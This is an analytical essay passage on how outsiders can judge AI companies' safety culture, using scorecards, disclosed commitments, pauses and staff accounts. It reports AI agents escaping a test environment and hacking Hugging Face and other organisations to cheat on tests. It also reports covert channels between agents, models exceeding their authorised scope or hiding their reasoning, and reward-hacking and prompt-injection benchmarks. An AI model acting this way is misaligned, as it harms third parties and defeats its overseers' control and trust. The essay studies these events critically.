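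For judging culture, the choice of interviewees matters much more. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 safety and research staff are afraid to raise concerns. An assessor who interviews 20 of the 100 at random has less than a one in 1,000 chance of missing all 30. If the company picks the 20, it can easily leave out all 30, perhaps unintentionally, because managers tend to recommend people they get on with.

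Fear can also affect conversations that the rules allow. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right about the dismissals, an assessor at OpenAI would now have to find out whether staff feel safe talking before relying on what they say.

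Time also limits these assessments. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. The new arrangements allow longer visits, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. Unlike DNB's supervisors, who don't have to negotiate a visit with each bank, the AI evaluators can see only what the companies have agreed to show them.

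On 5 November, METR published its first report on Anthropic since the October announcement, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. One of Anthropic's co-founders said the work was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, and the co-founder accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

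METR used its right to disclose that the redactions were important, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Companies seldom disclose this in their own safety reports. A report on safety culture might need fewer redactions. A finding that staff are afraid to delay a launch, for example, would not help a competitor build a better model, so a company would have a weak case for redacting it as a trade secret.

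## Scoring AI companies from their published documents

Few outsiders have the access that METR has at Anthropic, but anyone can read what a company publishes. Several groups use these documents to score AI companies so that investors, lawmakers and journalists can compare the companies. The non-profit SaferAI scores only their frontier safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers test results, research, incidents and companies' answers to a survey. Neither was designed to measure safety culture, but both give some credit for signs of it.

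### How SaferAI marks a framework

For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues broke risk management down into 65 criteria, such as whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. They grouped these under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Sparse detail scored 25%, and decent information with important gaps scored 50%. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

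The criteria carry different weights, but the four headings count equally. Anthropic's marks of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% give it an overall score of 34%, the highest of the twelve. OpenAI scored 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But they calculate that a company that matched the highest existing score on each criterion would get 54%, so most companies could score much higher by copying their competitors.

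SaferAI counts five companies as leading in capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside this group scored highest. The five could learn from the others, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

SaferAI read only the frameworks. Its 2024 ratings had used every public document, which could favour large companies that publish a lot, and a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. The narrower method is fairer in these respects, but it gives companies no credit for good practice they describe elsewhere.

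One researcher marked three of the headings and another marked governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team resolved most of its disagreements, so the final marks cannot show how often independent scorers would have differed. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 marks, so readers can challenge any of them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this, but an outside scorer would have been better placed to mark that framework.

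Small gaps between overall scores mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising a company's mark on one criterion from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to its overall score. About three such changes would close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Three criteria for culture

Three of SaferAI's 20 governance criteria concern culture. If the governance criteria were weighted equally, these three would make up about 4% of a company's overall score. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to culture, even if the scores on these three criteria are accurate.

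One criterion is "tone from the top", or how clearly the framework expresses leaders' commitment to managing risk. Anthropic, Amazon, G42 and xAI each scored 50%. xAI earned its score partly by stating that it "seriously considers safety and security" and partly by describing dangers such as losing control of advanced AI. Google DeepMind scored 10% because its framework included little about its leaders' commitment beyond a note that the document complements Google's other safety practices. Any company can easily write xAI's sentence, so that sentence's likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. Frameworks don't record what leaders tell staff in the week before a launch, which would be much more informative.

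NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, at 75%. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers. It also mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams to find early signs of danger. xAI and Anthropic each scored 50%, xAI for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic for requiring periodic information security training. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

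An auditor could check whether NVIDIA holds its drills, but would struggle to show that the company had failed to embed risk-aware practices. xAI said only that it might carry out a survey, so it cannot break that commitment, and a survey about the future of AI need not ask whether staff feel able to delay a launch. Anthropic's training may help prevent theft of its models, but employees could complete it every year at a company that never postpones a release. None of these marks depends on what managers did when safety conflicted with a deadline. Some of the eight companies with low marks may also have a strong safety culture that they did not think to describe in a document about catastrophic risk.

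For speak-up culture, Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. OpenAI's framework mentioned a policy for whistleblowers but included no promise to protect them from retaliation. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised this protection and let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the framework. Complaints about that executive could go to the board. Anthropic also said it would not impose non-disparagement agreements that could stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

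That last commitment comes closer to meeting Spence's condition than anything else in the three criteria. A company that wants to silence its critics loses a useful way to do so if it makes this commitment, and a former employee could expose a breach by producing the contract. But even a good reporting policy doesn't show whether people use it or what happens to them afterwards.

xAI's three marks for culture (50%, 50% and 75%) are close to Anthropic's (50%, 50% and 90%) and far above its own overall score of 16%. Perhaps xAI has a better culture than the rest of its framework suggests, but it seems more likely that language about culture is easy to produce. Stelling and colleagues themselves cite xAI as a company that did not follow through, because it released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing to share evaluation results.

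### What the marks can miss

Stelling and colleagues warn that their method can overrate a company that makes detailed commitments but follows through poorly, and underrate one that has good internal practices but a sparse document. They say outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They still defend giving sparse documents low marks, because they think companies ought to publish these practices. This scoring is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know what a framework commits a company to. It is less helpful to a job applicant who wants to know how the company behaves, because a careful company with a cautious legal department could score badly.

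The marks also record whether a framework describes a process, and in how much detail, but not whether the process is good. A company could score well for setting a clear danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also score well for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues say that detecting such problems would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards work.

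Publishing the scores may make the problem worse, as Goodhart's law implies. SaferAI gives each company specific suggestions for improving each mark, and a company can act on some of them by adding a paragraph to its framework. Appointing a risk officer or paying for an annual audit takes much more effort. Marks for wording about culture are probably the easiest to raise by adding text. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

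### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, published in July, assesses nine AI companies using 37 indicators in six domains, covering safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, governance, information sharing, and plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June and gave it to seven experts, who graded only the domains in their own fields and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

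Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) all received an F.

Expert judgement has an advantage over a fixed marking scheme because an expert can discount an impressive sentence that nothing else supports. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the experts agreed. Like an averaged survey answer, a domain grade of C could mean that every expert thought the company mediocre, or that some thought it good and others very poor.

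Some indicators also have little to do with how a company handles danger. Companies can get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a careful company might do neither. Mistral, a French company, releases open models, which users can download and modify. It told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may be a fair objection to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey after what the institute's president described as many requests.

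Between the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Part of that change may come from changes in the measurement, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. xAI had also answered the previous survey but not this one, so the experts had less information about it. On 2 December 2026, the institute's website showed no later edition.

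### Commitments as "an unreliable proxy"

The institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. This doesn't directly answer whether artifacts can stand in for culture, because the experts mainly compared the leaders' public statements with the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. They thought Google was largely uncooperative on policy, in contrast to the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, and xAI had said little about most policy questions apart from Elon Musk's personal support for an earlier California bill.

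A company might oppose a law it considers badly written and still postpone dangerous launches. The finding is therefore good evidence that leaders' speeches don't reliably predict lobbying, but weaker evidence about how staff treat a failed safety test.

The experts' comments on whistleblowing are more relevant to culture. They judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for instance, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Schein recommends looking for this kind of conflict between professed values and conduct. The experts disagreed about how to interpret the lack of reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where staff may have had nothing to report or may have been afraid to report it.

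The institute admits that by focusing on practices it can observe and document, it may undervalue things that are hard to measure, "such as safety culture". Only one of its 37 indicators is mainly about culture. That indicator covers whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, which the experts had to judge from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and other outside evidence. The survey went to the companies, and nobody asked a sample of their staff the same questions.

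### What companies say about their own frameworks

The institute also asked companies how far they had implemented their frameworks. Z.ai had not published one, and xAI did not answer the survey. The other four companies with frameworks gave these answers.

| Company | Implementation, according to the company | SaferAI's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Full | 20% |
| Anthropic | Substantial | 34% |
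| Meta | Substantial | 21% |
| OpenAI | In progress | 33% |

The form asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" to say what was still missing and when they expected to finish. Anthropic and Meta did neither in their published answers. Google DeepMind qualified its answer by saying it had implemented everything required by its policy and by the risks it had detected so far.

Google DeepMind claims the most progress on one of the less demanding frameworks in the table, while OpenAI claims the least on one of the more demanding ones. A loosely worded policy is easier to carry out in full. Under the version of Google DeepMind's framework that SaferAI marked, safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary", so the company would comply whether it updated them or not. OpenAI may also have judged itself more strictly when it filled in the form. The answers therefore can't show which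 company does the largest share of what it has promised, let alone which does the most for safety.

Another answer from Google DeepMind shows that a multiple-choice response can leave out relevant details. The institute asked companies whether the released version of their latest flagship model was the one that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the option saying that it had changed the model and described all the changes in its documentation. It added that the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention some very minor changes, although its fuller reports on new flagship models give more detail. Google DeepMind was more candid in this comment than in its choice of option, and without the comment readers would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

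Z.ai may do more than its published documents show. It would score nothing under SaferAI's method, because it has no framework to mark. Yet it told the institute that it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had held a live emergency drill in the past year. These measures are more concrete than many practices in published frameworks. But the institute says it cannot verify companies' claims, so Z.ai's answers could equally overstate what it does.

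### Do the two sets of scores agree?

If SaferAI and the institute both measure how well companies manage risk, they should rank the same companies in a similar order. Comparing their rankings is a test of convergent validity. Five companies appear in both.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Index, overall | SaferAI, governance | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (34%) | 1st (2.66) | 1st (49%) | 1st (B) |
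| OpenAI | 2nd (33%) | 2nd (2.28) | 2nd (35%) | 2nd (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 4th (20%) | 3rd (2.01) | 5th (12%) | 3rd (C−) |
| Meta | 3rd (21%) | 4th (1.32) | 4th (15%) | 4th (D+) |
| xAI | 5th (16%) | 5th (0.65) | 3rd (16%) | 5th (F) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)],

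where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies. In the overall rankings, Google DeepMind and Meta each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. In the governance rankings, Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by two places, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6.

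With only five companies, chance can produce a high correlation. Five of the 120 possible orderings would have a correlation of at least 0.9 with a given ranking, so unrelated rankings would agree this closely about 4% of the time. They would reach a correlation of 0.6 or more 17.5% of the time, which makes the agreement on governance unconvincing. The ranks also don't show how close some of the scores are. In SaferAI's overall ranking, less than a point separates Meta from Google DeepMind, so the overall rankings could have been identical if two or three marking decisions had gone differently.

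The agreement on overall scores is probably real, but the two projects are not fully independent. For the safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence supplied by SaferAI, although its own experts gave the grades. Dropping that domain would not change the index's order of the five companies, so the shared evidence does not fully explain the match. In each of the six domains, no company in the table has a better letter grade than one ranked above it overall. The same companies may be better at everything, or their good reputations may have led the experts to raise all their grades. SaferAI's marks vary more within a company. xAI, for example, scored 22% for identifying risks but 5% for reducing them.

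The projects also looked at different periods. SaferAI scored the framework that Anthropic published in May 2025 and replaced in February 2026, whereas the institute's evidence ran to June 2026. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, and using those ratings in the comparison would remove most of the gap.

The disagreement on governance is more relevant to culture. SaferAI's governance heading covers what a framework says about risk owners, committees, audits, culture and disclosure. xAI did comparatively well there, partly because of its promises to whistleblowers, while Google DeepMind lost marks for referring vaguely to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The institute's governance domain covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, including past cases. Google DeepMind also gave the institute unpublished information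 in its survey response, while xAI gave none. The two companies may therefore have swapped places because the two projects defined governance differently and because only one of the companies answered the survey.

More scorers would help show which results depend on one project's method. Stelling and colleagues report that another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute the difference from their own results to their focus on explicit commitments, since AI Lab Watch also counts things like published safety research. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that UC Berkeley evaluated several of the same companies' risk management in April 2026. Even if all these projects agreed, their scores might only reflect which companies have the staff to write good documents.

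### Using the scores, and testing them

The scores are most useful for finding gaps. SaferAI's median mark for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. An investor can ask a company about any of these gaps and point to any competitor that has adopted the missing practice. Repeated scoring with a fixed method can also show when a company weakens its framework, as SaferAI found at xAI and Google DeepMind.

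Individual marks are more useful than totals for judging culture. A reader could ignore marks for tone and give more weight to promises that an outsider can check and that a careless company would find hard to keep. Anthropic's commitment on non-disparagement would then count for more than NVIDIA's higher mark for risk culture.

Criterion validity is harder to establish because it requires an independent outcome. Stelling and colleagues say that raising the median framework to the best existing practice could make AI much safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. They suggest using model reports, case studies and interviews to check whether companies keep their commitments.

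Independent tests of the models are one possible outcome measure. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, led by GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results fit SaferAI's overall ranking fairly well.

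The results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads, do not match SaferAI's scores. Two other Google models resisted best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. The most vulnerable, at 94.3%, was an open model from NVIDIA, the company with SaferAI's highest mark for risk culture. This does not show that NVIDIA has a poor culture, because the models differ in design and purpose, and one model is not a fair sample of a company's work. But somebody who wanted to validate or discredit the scores could do either by choosing the right benchmark.

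A model's behaviour also depends heavily on technical skill, which a company can have without being careful. Skipped tests would be better evidence of culture, because they reflect managers' decisions. Researchers could list the tests promised in each framework that SaferAI scored, then count how many each company skipped over the following year. Making the list in advance would prevent them from picking the promises that suited their argument.

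## Whether AI companies kept their commitments, and what their staff report

In 2023 fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and reporting what the models could and could not do. The White House did not set up a system for checking whether the companies kept them.

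### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the full team of four discussed the rest. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, the most of any company, and Anthropic met 24. Apple met four, and the average was 16.

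These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Except on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, for example, but a company may protect its weights well and not say how, because the details could help a thief.

A high score doesn't always mean that a company kept a promise. Eight companies passed every indicator on watermarking (marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them) because they made no models that generate audio or images. All sixteen passed the indicator on joining a forum to share information because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of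 child sexual exploitation.

The indicator closest to safety culture measured whether a company gave its trust and safety team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and let the teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. A company's total score was a poor guide to the authority of its safety staff, since OpenAI had the highest total but failed this indicator, and Inflection passed with a total of only 11.

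The researchers also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. But some of the ten did little model development, so parts of the commitments hardly applied to them.

One precise promise can be easier to check than thirty vague ones. When xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, for instance, outsiders could see that the same day. This shows that xAI did not delay the launch for the document, but not whether it had run the tests, which matters more.

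### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. SaferAI found that xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened their frameworks between consecutive rounds of scoring. A researcher who compared their conduct only with the current text would miss the change and might record better compliance than before.

Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of the pledge, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone lets less careful developers set the pace. Critics saw the change as a retreat under commercial pressure, and the newsletter Transformer titled its article *The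 end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

The change removes most of what outsiders could learn from the pledge, because it drops the obligation when a rival is close, which is when a company has most to lose by stopping. Anthropic may still be right about the effect on safety, since a pause by one company achieves little if a rival would release a similar model a month later.

The old pledge had also constrained Anthropic less than it appeared to, since the company could withdraw it without penalty. Anthropic did at least change the policy openly, so outsiders could lower their expectations. They could not have done so if the company had kept the pledge on its website and ignored it.

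### Pauses and a withheld model

Later in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time and work for safety, much of it after an incident in July. OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a restricted test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, the agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and set up unauthorised channels to communicate with each other. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

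In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September it halted some training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. A few days later it cancelled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports.

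By 18 November OpenAI was calling the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a delay. According to Inc. Russia, the company said its developers had needed more time to bring the model up to internal safety standards. In December an independent tracker already had results for a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have lost a few months rather than a whole generation of products.

Anthropic said in late August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It also delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

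A pause is weaker evidence of a strong culture when it follows a public incident. In the earlier invented example, holding back a finished model had a likelihood ratio of 4. After a break-in that makes the news, lawmakers and customers are watching, and even a careless company may decide that a pause would do it less harm than a second break-in. If 90% of strong companies and 50% of weak ones would pause in those circumstances, the ratio is 1.8, and a pause raises the probability of a strong culture from 0.30 to only 0.44. Failing to pause would be much more informative, because it would lower the probability to 0.08.

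Responding well to an incident is still part of a safety culture, and Transocean fell short by not fully sharing the lessons of its North Sea near miss. OpenAI let outside investigators into its offices and, according to Yeni Şafak, introduced a framework for publicly reporting when its models take unauthorised actions or try to evade oversight. A company that cared only about its reputation could have investigated in private.

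How managers acted before July is more informative. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had raised concerns with executives about security and the monitoring of models before agents escaped. If executives postponed the repairs to keep to a schedule, they gave safety too little weight in the conflict that defines safety culture. But the warnings alone are weak evidence, because somebody in a large company has probably warned about almost anything that later goes wrong. Mint's account of the report does not establish how specific the warnings were or what the executives did about them.

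OpenAI's own review also found that in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, one of its models had got into a system belonging to Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved internal files and credentials. Outsiders could not have known this at the time, so the months before July looked less eventful than they were.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than the training pauses, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model reached the public, which is how a frontier safety framework is meant to work. Reuters reported in September that, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. But OpenAI made the decision less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, when releasing a second model that did not stay within its limits would have been very damaging. Anthropic's pretraining delay could be even stronger evidence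 if no incident prompted it, depending on how long it lasted and what it cost.

The next year or two should help show whether OpenAI's recent actions reflect its culture or were only a reaction to public attention. If they were only a reaction, the company will probably return to its old pace when attention fades, and safety tests will stop delaying its launches. It has built some things that should outlast the news coverage, such as Control Room, a system for monitoring the computing tasks its models carry out inside the company and stopping any that look dangerous. But Control Room, like a framework, is an artifact, and its value as evidence will depend on whether staff are willing to stop a task when a launch is near.

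In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its written commitment to pause, but that summer it paused some of its training. Somebody who had read only the policy would not have expected the pauses. In November its spokesperson said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, but that statement does not commit Anthropic to doing so.

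### What departing staff said

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, made one of the best-known criticisms of an AI company's culture when he resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his departure in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. According to Lawfare, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". Leike was well placed to know his team's computing budget, and others familiar with its work later supported him on that point, but his broader claim that OpenAI put products ahead of safety is harder to check.

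Two more researchers left AI companies in the same week of February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic complaining of "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planning to study poetry. His complaint was too general to test against a particular launch. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. She doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises to label the advertisements and stop them from influencing answers. Her objection was specific but had little to do with catastrophic risk.

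David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 bears more directly on whether artifacts indicate culture, because he helped produce some of the artifacts that might suggest OpenAI's culture was strong. In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He then published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

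Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it rushed from one launch to the next. He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. In his view, the practice came from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", which is natural in people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Such optimism is close to what Schein calls a basic underlying assumption. A published framework could list every test and safeguard without revealing that the people using it believed they could fix whatever went wrong.

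Financial Express reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He also cited a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast.

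OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. It said it was also working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, so that it could catch bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports its claim about holding back models. But Robinson was mainly criticising how much care OpenAI takes before it notices a danger, and the reply describes what it does afterwards.

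Robinson's essay is weaker evidence about how OpenAI compares with its rivals. He called incidents like the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry", given how fast people work. But he had seen only one company from the inside during those years. A job applicant who turned down OpenAI because of the essay could not assume another AI company would be more careful.

### Praise from people OpenAI dismissed

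Favourable accounts are harder to find, partly because contented employees have no resignation to explain. Some of the most credible praise for OpenAI comes from Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers it dismissed on 1 October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that until that week they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They had little reason to flatter their former employer, but the praise did help their argument, because their dismissal looks worse if they had been following the company's normal practice.

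A remark Korbak made before the dismissal does not have this problem. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a public post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said that debates about safety happened daily and were "often spirited and highly critical". Leaders can say this whether or not it is true, but their statement carries more weight because critics inside the company had said much the same.

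Robinson's account is compatible with those of the three researchers, who mostly described whether people could speak, while Robinson described what the company did. Staff may be free to argue against a launch and still lose the argument whenever a competitor is close. INSAG's definition requires that safety issues get priority, and open discussion helps with that only if managers sometimes change their plans because of it.

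### Who leaves and who may speak

People who resign are not a random sample of a company's staff, and they have a reason to blame the employer for a decision that may have had several causes. Their departure also skews what the remaining staff report. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's governance team, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that could match people at most tasks) were still there. Suppose the 14 who left would have rated the company's safety practices 2 out of 5 and the 16 who stayed would have rated them 4. The average rating would rise from 3.1 to 4 when the 14 left, even if the practices had not improved.

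Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. When he left, he was prepared to give up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement. Few people would do that for a complaint they did not believe, so it is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong about why managers made their decisions.

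How much we can learn from a public resignation depends on how free staff are to speak. In this invented example, two companies each have 100 safety staff. At the company with the stronger safety culture, 10 think the company regularly puts its schedule ahead of safety, and at the weaker one 60 do. The table shows the probability that at least one of these critics goes public in a given year.

| Chance that each critic goes public (invented numbers) | Stronger company | Weaker company |
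|---|---|---|
| 5% at both companies | 40% | 95% |
| 5% at the stronger company, 0.5% at the weaker one | 40% | 26% |

A year without public criticism from staff is a very good sign about a company's safety culture if staff at all companies are equally free to speak. But if contracts or fear keep staff quiet at a company with a weaker safety culture, public criticism is more likely to come from a company with a stronger one, and an outsider who counted complaints would rank the two in the wrong order.

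In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind said in a public letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories offered few details. Readers could not tell whether they had little to report or were complying with the agreements.

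Journalists can partly correct for selection bias by speaking to many people, including some who have not left. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in The Atlantic that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The article reported that before the board tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, the directors had learned of a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, an internal safety body. This claim is more useful than a general complaint about culture because it could be checked against records. The existence of such a body reveals little by itself, because its protocols can be breached.

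Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. According to IBTimes UK, the sources described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations, and that were difficult or sometimes impossible to control in testing. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems were still solvable. Employees also feared that leaders would put profit before safety. This fear is a prediction, so it is weaker evidence than an account of a decision leaders had already made. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

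Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition asking the US government to control the pace of AI development. The number of signatures suggests that worry about speed was not confined to a few people who later resigned. But Altman endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, so signing may not have taken much courage. An employee can also want the whole industry to slow down while trusting their own company.

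### What whistleblowing records add

Readers can check a company's whistleblowing policy against what happened to the people who spoke up. OpenAI's record is hard to interpret because its best-known dismissals involve both safety and confidentiality. In April 2024 it dismissed researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

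The three dismissals of October 2026 followed a press article about a model design that makes an AI's reasoning less visible to people. The Free Press Journal, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, partly through self-deleting messages. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. The three deny leaking to the press or breaking any rules. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, although talking to METR was his job.

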